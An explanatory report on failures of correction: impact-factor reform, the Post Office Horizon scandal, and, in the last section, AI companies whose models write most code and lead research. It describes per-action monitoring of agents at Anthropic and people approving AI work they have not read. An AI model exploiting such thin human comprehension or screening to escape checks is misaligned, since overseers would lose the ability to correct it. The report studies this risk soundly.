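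Citations are also only a proxy for quality. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies that compared impact factors with signs of careful work. Social psychology journals with the highest impact factors tended to publish studies with smaller samples. In clinical trials, the impact factor did not significantly predict how many of ten quality criteria a trial met. In molecular biology, papers in journals with higher impact factors tended to give less of the information others need to repeat the work.

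The impact factor still carries some information, since 41% is more than 27%, and the difference adds up over many papers. *Can the Journal Impact Factor Be Used as a Criterion* (2017) notes that candidates have usually published several papers, which makes the measure attractive. But for older papers, a committee could look up those papers' citations instead. The case for using the impact factor is strongest for junior researchers, whose papers are too new to have many citations.

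### How it came to decide careers

Eugene Garfield created the impact factor to help libraries choose journals, and said it was unsuitable for judging individuals. Universities came to use it for that anyway. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* quotes an academic whose department multiplied each person's papers by the impact factors of the journals and based hiring and promotion partly on the result. An institute at Loyola University Chicago multiplied a paper's citations by its journal's impact factor, so a paper with ten citations would score 20 if the impact factor was 2 and 80 if it was 8. Reviewers for funding organisations also use the measure, and institutions in some countries pay bonuses for papers in high-scoring journals.

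One reason hiring committees judge papers by their journals is lack of time. Suppose 80 people apply for a job, each lists ten papers, and a paper takes two hours to read. Reading everything would take one person 1,600 hours, close to a working year, while looking up the journals would take a day or two.

### Campaigns against it since 2012

Seglen, a critic whom McKiernan and colleagues cite, wrote an article for the BMJ in 1997 on why nobody should use impact factors to evaluate research. The first large organised campaign came 15 years later, at a meeting of the American Society for Cell Biology. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, or DORA, asks institutions not to use journal metrics as a substitute for judging individual papers. Other initiatives followed:

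| Year | Initiative | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | DORA | 27,510 individuals and organisations, by DORA's own count |
| 2015 | Leiden Manifesto | Ten principles from specialists in research metrics, with no pledge to sign |
| 2019 | Recognition & Rewards | Dutch universities, medical centres, research institutes and funders |
| 2020 | Hong Kong Principles | Principles for rewarding research integrity |
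| 2022 | Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment | 921 organisations by early 2026 |

Most DORA signatories are individuals. DORA's *Statement on Adherence to the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (2021) listed more than 17,000 individuals and 2,000 organisations. According to the statement, DORA is not a regulator, but it expects organisations to show their own communities how they are keeping their commitment. The total number of signatories rose from 22,311 in November 2022, according to *Exploring the merits of research performance measures*, to 27,510 in a later count on DORA's website.

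The 2022 agreement requires more of its signatories, most of whom belong to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). They commit to abandoning inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each). According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, they have a year to submit an action plan and until 2027 to complete one review of their assessment practices.

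The Dutch programme began with a joint position paper, which its backers wrote after a year of meetings and dozens of site visits. ScienceGuide covered the launch in *Dutch universities and research funders move away from the impact factor* (2019). A few institutions have changed their own rules. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports that Ghent University and Utrecht University have stopped using the impact factor to evaluate individuals. The Swiss National Science Foundation asks researchers in biology and medicine to list only their four most important contributions, whatever the journal. In the example of 80 applicants, this would cut the reading from 1,600 hours to 640, removing much of the reason to use the impact factor as a shortcut.

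### What promotion rules contain

The baseline comes from McKiernan and colleagues, who collected 864 review, promotion and tenure documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada and searched them for mentions of the impact factor and close equivalents such as "high-impact journal".

| Type of university | Number | Mention the impact factor |
|---|---|---|
| Research-intensive | 57 | 23 (40%) |
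| Mainly master's degrees | 39 | 7 (18%) |
| Mainly undergraduate | 33 | 0 |

Of the 30 universities that mentioned the impact factor, 26 supported its use in at least one document, four expressed caution, and none prohibited it. The count excludes vaguer phrases such as "top-tier journal", which some committee members probably take to mean the same thing. None of the 129 universities had signed DORA, so the audit shows how little the reform had spread among them by 2019, but not whether signing makes a difference.

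*Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) examines 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. Weighted by the number of researchers in each country, 92% of the policies use quantitative measures of research output and 77% use qualitative ones. Policies covering 11% of candidates explicitly warn against misusing citation metrics. According to Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions ‘rely too much on metrics’*, 73% of university policies in the Global South mention whether a journal appears in the major indexes, compared with 11% in the Global North.

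Italy's National Research Council (CNR) signed the 2022 agreement that November. In July 2023 it opened promotion rounds whose official rules cited the agreement, but it let 90 committees write their own scoring criteria. In *Mind the Gap*, Di Donato, Mannocci and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,090 criteria. In the two rounds for researchers, 82.8% of fields had at least one criterion that broke the commitment on journal and publication metrics.

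That figure overstates the failure. Di Donato and colleagues count a whole field if it had even one bad criterion, and they also count committees that automatically gave some types of publication fewer points than others. Only about 16% of the criteria for research products in these rounds scored work by where it was published. Some committees that used such criteria explicitly named the impact factor, and others used journal rankings or official lists of top journals. In the separate rounds for technologists, no committee did this.

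The criteria are better evidence of practice than most promotion documents because Italian candidates can challenge decisions in court, which gives committees good reason to follow the criteria they publish. But Di Donato and colleagues, who all work at CNR, did not compare the criteria with those from CNR's 2020 round, so signing may or may not have reduced the use of journal metrics.

Surveys show the same gap between promises and practice. In the coalition's 2024 survey, cited by Di Donato and colleagues, 70.9% of institutions said reform was under way or planned, but only 10.9% said they had fully carried it out. In Britain, about three quarters of 60 institutions were taking strategic action, according to UKRN, a network that promotes reproducible research. But among those with both a responsible assessment policy and a promotion policy, the two were inconsistent at about 53%.

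Even the Dutch Recognition & Rewards programme, one of the most coordinated national efforts, has trouble bringing reform into the workplace. It surveyed academics in January 2024 and January 2026, and calls the second results "encouraging and confronting" because academics broadly support its aims but have seen too little evidence of their institutions' policies. The programme ends in late 2026.

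### Why agreement has not been enough

Most steps of correction have gone fairly well here. Independent evidence exists, competent people have interpreted it, and many institutions agree on the problem. The reform then stalls between an institution's leaders and the committees that evaluate its researchers.

SwissCore's *ARRA 3 years on* summarises a European Commission study of 263 action plans, published in June 2026. The biggest obstacle it describes is that institutions are waiting for changes in national laws, funders' rules or ministry decisions. Staff also lack time, and some are tired of reform.

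Competition makes it risky to be the first to abandon impact factors. A young researcher at a university that ignores them may later apply to one that uses them. Dutch critics worried that the new approach would damage the country's position in science, though the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, thought it would strengthen that position (Ad Valvas' *Dijkgraaf tries to mitigate concerns over ‘Recognition and Rewards’*). The risk of moving first is close to Clarke's mechanism of short-term incentives.

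The journal eLife provides a small test of whether institutions will bear that risk. UKSG's *Over 100 institutions and funders confirm recognition of eLife papers* reports that, after eLife lost its impact factor, more than 100 institutions and funders said they would still recognise papers published there. This is encouraging, but it is another promise. To know whether they kept it, we would need to see whether researchers with eLife papers still get jobs and grants at the same rate as before.

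### Four kinds of failed reform

A reform has failed if, by a stated deadline, the old measure or a close substitute still helps to decide who gets jobs and money. This can happen in four ways:

| Kind of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The institution refuses the reform or never takes it up | None of the universities that McKiernan and colleagues studied had signed DORA |
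| Adoption on paper only | The institution makes a commitment, but its committees keep the old measure | CNR committees that named the impact factor in 2023 |
| Replacement by a similar metric | Committees switch to a measure with the same fault | Scoring papers by a journal's rank instead of its impact factor |
| Reversal | Committees drop the old measure and later bring it back | No clear case in the audits |

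A university that has not signed DORA may never have considered it, which is a weaker kind of rejection than voting against it. It may also already have good promotion rules.

Replacement is harder to judge. CiteScore averages citations over four years instead of two, and the Scimago ranking gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals. Both score whole journals, so neither fixes the problem in the example of journals A and B. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) cites DORA and the 2022 agreement, then proposes a new citation indicator for assessing researchers in Ireland. The indicator uses citations to a researcher's own papers, and its stated advantages over peer review are objectivity, reproducibility and scale. It is an improvement if the impact factor's fault was averaging over a journal, but only a similar metric if the fault was counting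 citations instead of reading papers.

*COARA will not save science from the tyranny of administrative evaluation* (2024) takes a stricter view, arguing that the 2022 agreement changes only the technology of evaluation and leaves administrators evaluating research. By that standard, the reform would fail even if every signatory carried it out in full. The standard seems too strict for detecting a lost ability to correct proxy drift, because the agreement's supporters never set out to abolish evaluation.

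Reversals are the hardest to find. Separate studies by McKiernan, Lim and Di Donato, with their respective colleagues, each described policies at one point in time, so they would have missed a university that dropped the impact factor and later restored it. A committee can also go back to judging research by its journal without changing any written policy. A failure to replace a computer system, such as the British Post Office's Horizon, is easier to detect because the old system is still running.

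### How the deadline changes the verdict

The same facts about CNR support different verdicts depending on the test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| CNR signs the agreement | Passed in November 2022 |
| Its official promotion rules cite the commitments | Passed in July 2023 |
| No committee scores papers by journal | Failed in 2023 |
| Promotions no longer depend on journals | Unknown |
| CNR completes a review of its practices | Due by 2027 |

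The committees failed their test within about a year of CNR's signature, which is early to conclude that the reform won't work. But waiting also has a drawback, because CNR is supposed to hold promotion rounds every two years and has announced none since 2023. The criteria from that year are still the latest ones candidates have to go by.

The failure rate depends just as much on the definition. By 2024, about 89% of the institutions in the coalition's survey had failed if failure means not having fully carried out a reform, but at most 29% had if it means having no reform under way or planned. DORA has had much longer, yet few of the policies that Lim and colleagues had collected eleven years after it began contained even a warning about metrics. DORA failed as an attempt to end the practice worldwide within a decade, although UKRN credits it and later initiatives with prompting many British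 institutions to start reforming.

It isn't clear how many reforms there have been. The five initiatives could be counted as separate, disappointing attempts. But the 2022 agreement builds on DORA and the Leiden Manifesto, so they could also be counted as one long reform that is still unfinished after 14 years. The third warning sign would be present only if they are counted separately. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by tracking institutions instead of campaigns, and recording whether each institution's criteria still use the old measure five and ten years after it promised to stop.

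### Whether silence would be worse

A new reform campaign suggests that the previous one didn't fully succeed. It also shows that people still notice the problem, feel free to complain and think they can change something. As correction gets harder, the number of campaigns will probably rise at first and then fall as people give up. A decade without one could mean that the measure works well or that people have given up on changing it.

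The number of campaigns therefore needs to be read alongside how widely institutions use the measure and what people privately think of it. With invented figures for four university systems over 15 years:

| | Policies using the measure, start to end | Campaigns | Academics who object at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting slowly | 40% to 9% | 3 | 25% |
| Blocked | 40% to 39% | 3 | 60% |
| Resigned | 40% to 44% | 0 | 60% |
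| Content | 40% to 40% | 0 | 10% |

A system whose members are resigned is in the worst state, but a count of failed reforms would make it look as healthy as one whose members are content. Anonymous surveys can distinguish the two. *Value dissonance in research(er) assessment* (2023) surveyed researchers and found that they thought their institutions undervalued activities such as mentoring and helping colleagues. Together with the Dutch results, this suggests that many academics are dissatisfied and still willing to say so. A low level of objection would be less reassuring if academics had never known another system, because they might not see what was wrong with the measure.

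It also matters whether each attempt gets further than the last. DORA asked for signatures and left organisations to explain themselves. The 2022 agreement added action plans and a deadline, and by 2026 researchers were checking individual committees' criteria. This looks more like slow progress than the same failure repeated. If the next campaign asked only for more signatures, that would suggest repeated failure instead.

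It remains unknown whether use of the impact factor is falling. McKiernan's 40% of research-intensive universities can't be compared with the 11% of university policies in the Global North that mention journal indexing, because the first is a share of universities with a mention in any document and the second is a share of policies that mention a different criterion. *CoARA by numbers* offers a repeatable way to track participation across 3,439 European institutions, but as Leiden Madtrics' *Launch of a new tool to track CoARA signatories* warns, a signature doesn't show how seriously an organisation takes the agreement.

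Repeating the 2019 audit would be more informative. McKiernan and colleagues published their coding and archived links to the public documents, so others could check the same universities again. If about 40% of the research-intensive universities still mentioned the impact factor in 2029, after 17 years of campaigning, correction at those universities would look blocked. If that share had halved, the repeated campaigns would look more like persistence.

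### Facts for comparison, 1997 to 2026

| | Journal impact factor |
|---|---|
| Sign visible | Reforms kept falling short, often through adoption on paper only |
| When | By 2019, seven years after DORA began |
| Who held the data | Universities and their committees; outside researchers and some CNR staff collected and published the criteria |
| Time until acknowledgement | About 15 years, from Seglen's 1997 article to DORA in 2012; many institutions have still not acknowledged the problem |
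| Correction | Partial: a few universities and funders changed their rules, but many committees still use journal metrics |

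## The Post Office's Horizon system: disputes decided by its own records, and the cost of leaving it

Horizon is the computer system that British post offices use to serve customers and keep their accounts. From 2000 the Post Office treated Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing from branches, and it prosecuted hundreds of the people who worked there. The figures were unreliable, but when people questioned them, the Post Office answered with Horizon's own records. This is the fifth warning sign. The Post Office has been trying to replace Horizon since 2013 and still depends on it, which is relevant to the fourth sign, the rising cost of leaving.

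Horizon's cash figure is a proxy for the money that should be in a branch. Software faults made the figure wrong, so this case, like Argentina's false index, is not proxy drift in the strict sense. Correcting the error took about two decades.

### How a software fault looked like missing cash

The High Court judge Fraser explains in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) how Horizon calculates what a branch should hold at the end of a trading period. It starts with the branch's opening cash and stock, adds what comes in and subtracts what goes out. Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, takes £3,000 in deposits and pays out £2,000 in pensions. It should hold £11,000, and it does. If Horizon counts one £1,000 deposit twice, it calculates that the branch should hold £12,000 and shows a shortfall of £1,000. No money is missing, but Horizon would show the same shortfall if an assistant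 had stolen £1,000.

Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 faults, some of which lasted for years. One, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, had effects from 2000 to 2010. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) reports that the High Court found evidence that 22 bugs had lasting effects on branch accounts. One witness, who had trained other subpostmasters (the people who run branches), followed the usual steps to move £2,000 from one terminal to another, and the money disappeared from the system.

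A subpostmaster who disagreed with Horizon could not record a dispute in it. They had to phone a helpline, and the Post Office then treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt. The branch could not start a new trading period until they had declared the accounts complete. They could pay the shortfall themselves, have it deducted from future income, or enter a false cash figure to make the accounts balance. Entering a false figure exposed them to a charge of false accounting, even if no money was missing.

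They could check very little. The Post Office's own account of the 2019 ruling, in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, describes who had access to what:

| Record | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Cash and stock in the branch | The subpostmaster |
| Reports and lists of transactions | The subpostmaster, for 42 days and later 60 |
| Every keystroke made in the branch (the audit data) | Fujitsu, the supplier, and the Post Office on request |
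| Logs of known errors | Fujitsu, though the Post Office had a contractual right to them |
| Changes that Fujitsu made to branch accounts from outside | Fujitsu, which kept poor records of them |

A subpostmaster could print out the transactions, but the printout for one day at a busy branch would have been as long as a courtroom. Fujitsu probably changed branch data about once a day over the life of the system. Any transaction it inserted would appear in the accounts as the subpostmaster's own.

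### The prosecution of Seema Misra

Seema Misra became a subpostmaster in 2005. By her account, the figures did not balance on any day of her on-site training, although the trainer watched each transaction. In the second week they were about £200 short. The trainer rang the helpline and followed its instructions, and the shortfall doubled.

After an audit at Misra's branch in West Byfleet on 14 January 2008, the Post Office accused her of a shortfall of £74,609.84. She told investigators that staff had been stealing, and admitted that she had entered false cash figures because she was afraid of losing her job. In March 2009 she pleaded guilty to six counts of false accounting but denied theft. Her trial for theft began that May and stopped almost at once, when she suggested that errors in Horizon accounted for some of the losses.

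Her lawyers then asked for Horizon's data. Post Office staff objected to the cost, because the contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests they could make each year. The defence eventually received some audit data, but it was filtered and didn't cover the whole period. In January 2010 a Post Office official listed an article about Horizon's integrity as sensitive material, on the grounds that it could help the defence blame the system, even though the defence had supplied the article.

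Charles McLachlan, a professor, wrote six reports for the defence suggesting ways Horizon might have gone wrong, including the Callendar Square bug. The prosecution's expert, Gareth Jenkins, who worked for Fujitsu, ruled out that bug and rejected most of the other suggestions. He conceded that the system might have errors, but said they could not explain so large a loss. The defence asked the court three times to stop the case because the Post Office had not disclosed enough, and the court refused each time.

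Days before the main trial, the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug then affecting about 40 branches. It existed only in the new online version of Horizon, so it could not have caused Misra's losses, but the Post Office has since conceded that it should have told the defence about it.

The jury convicted Misra of theft on 21 October 2010, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The day after the verdict, a senior Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would discourage others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

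Misra maintained throughout that staff had stolen some of the money, which made her defence harder to believe. Another subpostmaster, Janet Skinner, suspected a member of staff because she thought such a large sum couldn't just go missing. Without the logs, neither the subpostmasters nor a jury could tell theft from a software fault. When the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's convictions in April 2021, it noted that nobody had ever proved an actual loss.

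### Why winning in court proved nothing about Horizon

In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office accountant, called Horizon robust in an internal report and cited the record of prosecutions as evidence. In January 2012 the board asked for reassurance about press criticism of the system and was told, among other things, that the Post Office had won every criminal case in which it relied on Horizon's integrity.

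A record of convictions is evidence that Horizon's data are sound only if courts convict less often when the data are faulty. Suppose courts convict 95% of defendants when the money is really missing, and also 95% when Horizon is wrong, because nobody outside can see the logs. A hundred convictions in a row are then equally likely either way and shouldn't change anyone's opinion of Horizon. If open logs reduced the conviction rate to 50% when Horizon is wrong, ten convictions in a row would be about 600 times as likely with sound data as with faulty data.

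Plea bargains made the convictions even less informative, because some defendants had agreed not to blame Horizon. The Post Office charged Josephine Hamilton with theft even though its own investigator had reported no evidence that she had stolen anything. It dropped the charge only on condition that she repaid more than £36,000 and did not blame the computer. Another defendant, Hughie Thomas, had to accept that Horizon was working perfectly.

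Evidence from other sources made little difference. In 2001 Royal Mail engineers saw phantom transactions appear at a branch, but Fujitsu still blamed the staff. The Post Office promised a full investigation to the MP of another subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs. The investigation seems to have consisted of Fujitsu's assurance that there was "nothing wrong with the kit", according to a 2019 judgment in the *Post Office Group Litigation*. The fines on Argentine economists were based on the same kind of evidence.

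Ismay's report considered an independent review. It warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court, and that if the Post Office seemed to doubt Horizon, all its prosecutions would have to stop and past ones would come into question. Each new conviction therefore gave the Post Office more to lose by checking the system.

### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to keep computer records out of English criminal trials unless the prosecution could show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the rule removed because a prosecution could fail on its technical requirements alone. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, just as Horizon was reaching branches.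 Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

This presumption is sensible for most machines, because few prosecutors could prove from scratch that every till and cash machine works. But a defendant who wants to rebut it needs evidence of faults. At the Post Office, this evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs, and the Court of Appeal knew of no prosecution in which the Post Office had disclosed them.

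The old rule, section 69, might not have saved the subpostmasters. The Post Office could have satisfied it with a statement from Jenkins, who signed several saying he fully believed Horizon recorded data accurately. The Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose, which would have been just as damaging under section 69. Still, the old rule put the burden of proof on the side that could get the logs.

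Reform has been slow. Nicholas Bohm and a co-author raised the problem with a parliamentary committee in January 2011, according to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), which sets out proposals the justice ministry had requested. The government opened a call for evidence in January 2025 (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025) and said in its press release that Horizon had proved the presumption flawed. The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when peers discussed changing it through the rules of court procedure (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*).

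### Investigators who saw only part of the evidence

The Post Office eventually appointed independent investigators, Second Sight, in July 2012. They concluded that Horizon could in some circumstances be systemically flawed from a user's point of view. Second Sight also recorded Misra's account of her training. The Post Office replied that it had no record of the trainer's call and that the transaction logs from that time were no longer available.

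The Post Office also withheld evidence that would have helped the investigators at Second Sight. In 2014 the accountancy firm Deloitte found two ways Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts, but the Post Office never told Second Sight, according to Stotles' *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract* (2026). Stotles sells procurement data, and its history relies partly on press reports. Stotles also reports that a barrister's review in February 2016 warned of possible miscarriages of justice, and that only four people had copies. The Post Office then began checking all Horizon transactions since 1999, but cancelled the check that June on legal advice, after subpostmasters had sued.

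Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office on prosecutions, had already written in July 2013 that Jenkins knew of at least two bugs and had left them out of his statements. Clarke told the Post Office to collect all known faults in one place and disclose them to defendants, including those already convicted. The Post Office set up a weekly call for this purpose. After the third call, Clarke heard that someone had ordered the minutes destroyed.

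### What changed in Bates v Post Office

The case that ended the circular reliance on Horizon's records is named after Alan Bates, one of about 580 people who sued the Post Office together. A single defendant in a criminal court had only one branch's figures and whatever the prosecutor chose to disclose. The group could show similar problems in many branches, and its own IT expert could study Fujitsu's records.

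The Post Office resisted handing over the known error logs. It first denied that they existed, then called them irrelevant, then said that Fujitsu controlled them. Two weeks before the experts were due to exchange documents, it produced 218,000 error records. Both sides' experts eventually agreed that Horizon had many bugs.

Much of this evidence came from inside the supplier, so it was not independent measurement in the usual sense. But Fujitsu's engineers had written the error records to track faults, while the branch accounts contained the results of those faults. Comparing the two could show that a shortfall was false, which rereading the accounts alone could not.

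On 16 December 2019 Fraser ruled that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that both it and the first online version had created a material risk of false shortfalls. The Post Office had settled with the claimants shortly before the judgment.

### Convictions and redress

Sources count the convictions differently. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives the commonly reported total of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, which also includes cases brought by other prosecutors.

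In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 people before it. The Post Office had argued that the other three cases did not depend on Horizon data. Hearing hundreds more appeals one by one would have taken years, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act.

Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* (2026) that by late October 2026 redress had passed £1.7 billion and 87% of claims were settled. People whom the Post Office had wrongly prosecuted had until summer 2027 to apply, and the government announced an investigation into software that branches had used before Horizon. In June 2026 a committee of MPs had called on Fujitsu to make an immediate interim payment (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*).

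Claimants in the High Court disputed losses of only about £18 million. The redress covers far more people and compensates them for prison, bankruptcy and ruined reputations as well as lost money, but the difference between the two sums gives some idea of how expensive late correction can be.

### Three attempts to replace Horizon

Horizon began in 1996, when the Post Office and the Benefits Agency hired ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed, to build a swipe-card system for paying benefits. The Benefits Agency pulled out in 1999, and the Post Office turned what was left into an accounting system, against the advice of its own IT specialists, according to Stotles.

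The first attempt to replace Horizon started in 2013 under a £100 million contract with several suppliers, including IBM. The Post Office cancelled the project in 2015 when it became too complex, paid IBM millions of pounds for work already done, and went back to Fujitsu.

In the second attempt, New Branch IT, the Post Office planned to build its own system. It announced the plan in April 2021, more than a year after losing in the High Court. The project was supposed to take three years and cost £200 million, but estimates rose to as much as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. The Post Office's new chair, Nigel Railton, said the project had been "set up to fail", and the Post Office abandoned it.

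In 2025 the Post Office turned to outside suppliers. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* puts the new plan at £492 million: £322.8 million for a company to take over Horizon and £169.2 million for new till software.

| Date of estimate | Plan | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Several suppliers, including IBM | £100 million | Cancelled in 2015 |
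| 2021 | New Branch IT, built in-house | £200 million | March 2024 |
| Before its cancellation | New Branch IT | Up to £2 billion | Abandoned |
| 2025 | Two contracts with outside suppliers | £492 million | No firm date; Horizon could survive in some form until 2033 |

The amounts don't all cover the same things. The 2025 figure includes at least five years of running Horizon and ten years of till software, so the drop from £2 billion doesn't mean leaving has become cheaper. The rise from £200 million to £2 billion may also be due more to a poor first estimate than to growth in the cost of leaving.

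The Post Office has kept extending its 1999 agreement with Fujitsu. The year to March 2026 cost £40.8 million, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office Horizon scandal victims criticise £40M Fujitsu contract extension*. In answer to a freedom of information request, the Post Office said the following year would cost £41 million before VAT. According to its notice for that extension, a further six to twelve months may be necessary, which would keep Fujitsu until between September 2027 and March 2028.

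The new contracts were late too. In 2026 the Post Office hired Accenture to take over Horizon from Fujitsu and build the back end of the replacement system. The contract for the till software was still unsigned on 17 June, and on 30 June the Post Office put off signing it for the third time, as Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported. OneView Commerce (2026) announced on 24 August that it had won the contract. A third company, Escher, will supply software for setting up new products in branches, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*.

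### What makes leaving expensive

The Post Office sells services for hundreds of other organisations, including banks, energy companies and the agency that collects vehicle tax. Fraser explains that these services differ, so Horizon needs some unique software for each client, both at the counter and in the back office. The Post Office has kept adding services since 1998, and each new one adds to the work of replacing Horizon. It cannot switch Horizon off until a new system can handle every service that the Post Office means to keep.

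The Post Office also depends on Fujitsu for knowledge of the system. According to Stotles, the latest extension notice says that Horizon is written in outdated versions of programming languages and that the Post Office could not simply hand it to another supplier. In 2021 the Post Office had to arrange access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property to prepare for its exit. Richard Roll, who worked on Horizon support from 2001 to 2004, told the public inquiry that his team mainly tried to keep the system running and avoid penalties, and that finding the underlying coding problems was a bonus. Years of patching the system this way presumably left few people who fully understand it. This resembles the second warning sign, though no one seems to have counted how many people at Fujitsu or the Post Office still know the code.

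The Post Office can't close for a few months to change systems either. It has more than 11,500 branches, and customers of over 30 banks and other lenders rely on them for cash. When it hired Accenture, the Post Office prioritised keeping services running, so Fujitsu will keep supporting Horizon until they agree a timetable for Fujitsu's exit. In the meantime, the Post Office has to pay for both systems.

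An estimate of exit cost should leave out whatever the organisation would have spent anyway. The Post Office needs some kind of till system, so only part of the price of new software counts as a cost of leaving Horizon. The extra costs come from moving data, rebuilding connections, training staff and running two systems at once. Training is probably a small part. If three people in each of 11,500 branches needed two days of training at £120 a day each, it would cost about £8.3 million, compared with £41 million for one more year of Fujitsu.

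The annual extensions also make it tempting to wait. The two contracts planned in 2025 come to about £410 million before VAT, which would pay for ten years of extensions at the current price. The comparison is rough, because Accenture's contract includes running Horizon. But a manager who looks only one year ahead will nearly always find it cheaper to extend again, and the next manager will face the same choice with more services to move.

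### Which warnings came first

| Year | Warning | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Subpostmasters report unexplained shortfalls, and internal documents blame Horizon for some of them | The Post Office |
| 2001 | Engineers see phantom transactions | Royal Mail and Fujitsu |
| From 2000 | Convictions rise far above their earlier rate | Mainly the Post Office, which brought most of the cases |
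| 2009 | *Computer Weekly* reports on the problems, and two MPs pass on complaints | The public and ministers |
| 2015 | The first replacement project fails | The Post Office and its suppliers |

The rise in convictions should have been obvious. Mayer Brown counts 90 in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, compared with more than 50 a year from 1999 to 2015. The Post Office had chosen these people for positions of trust, so a sixfold increase was reason enough to check some of the shortfalls against the audit data, even if it thought a better system was catching more thieves.

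Horizon was already difficult to replace before anyone in authority admitted its failure. The first replacement project collapsed four years before the High Court ruling. Most of the difficulty seems to come from the number of services and the age of the code, and an accurate system of the same size would have had the same problems. The failure may have made replacement harder, because the Post Office insisted Horizon was robust and so had less reason to replace it early, when it was simpler.

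There is less evidence that the cost of leaving Horizon caused the denial. In his report, Ismay worried about prosecutions and appeals, not the price of new software. A July 2010 note on another prosecution comes closer to showing a link. It described winning as vital because a defeat could "bring the whole of the Royal Mail system down".

The cost of leaving Horizon was a poor early warning sign. The first failed attempt to replace it came after the Post Office had prosecuted most of its victims. This sign would also give many false alarms, because many banks and government departments run old software that is expensive to replace, and few of them have sent innocent people to prison because of it. The way the Post Office settled disputes was a much earlier and more specific sign. It would have been clear in 2000 to anyone who asked what evidence, other than Horizon's own figures, would persuade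 the Post Office that a shortfall was false.

The difficulty of replacing Horizon did not prevent correction of the worst harm, since the courts and Parliament quashed convictions while it was still running. Fraser also found the version in use by 2019 far more robust than its predecessors. Repairing a system can be a reasonable alternative to replacing it, though Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* says Horizon still produces account discrepancies.

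### Facts for comparison, 2000 to 2026

| | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Sign visible | Disputes settled by the metric in question; later, a high cost of leaving |
| When | From 2000 inside the Post Office and from 2009 in public; exit cost by 2015 |
| Who held the data | Fujitsu, with a right of access for the Post Office |
| Time until acknowledgement | About 19 years, from internal documents in November 2000 to the High Court ruling in December 2019 |
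| Correction | Convictions: largely, in 2021 and 2024. Redress: 87% of claims settled by October 2026. Horizon is still in use, and the legal presumption was still in force in March 2026 |

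## AI companies: research done and reviewed by AI

Leading AI companies now use their own models to write most of their code, run experiments and check the results. Fujitsu's engineers could at least read the error records that eventually cleared the subpostmasters, but the people responsible for a piece of research at an AI company may never have read the code behind it. Observers can look for several of the warning signs at these companies at the same time, and the figures change within months instead of decades, though nobody has shown that the companies can no longer correct their mistakes.

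### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes how a team at the company built a product under a rule of "no manually-written code".

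*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August, up from 1% in March. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the person can do all this without understanding the result. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

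In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens each action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion of these decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. People could not do this by hand, because at five seconds a decision it would take about 8,700 of them working full time.

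OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. People still set the priorities and often step in. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. At Anthropic, staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less for a year. That could mean that Claude's work has improved, that people check it less, or both.

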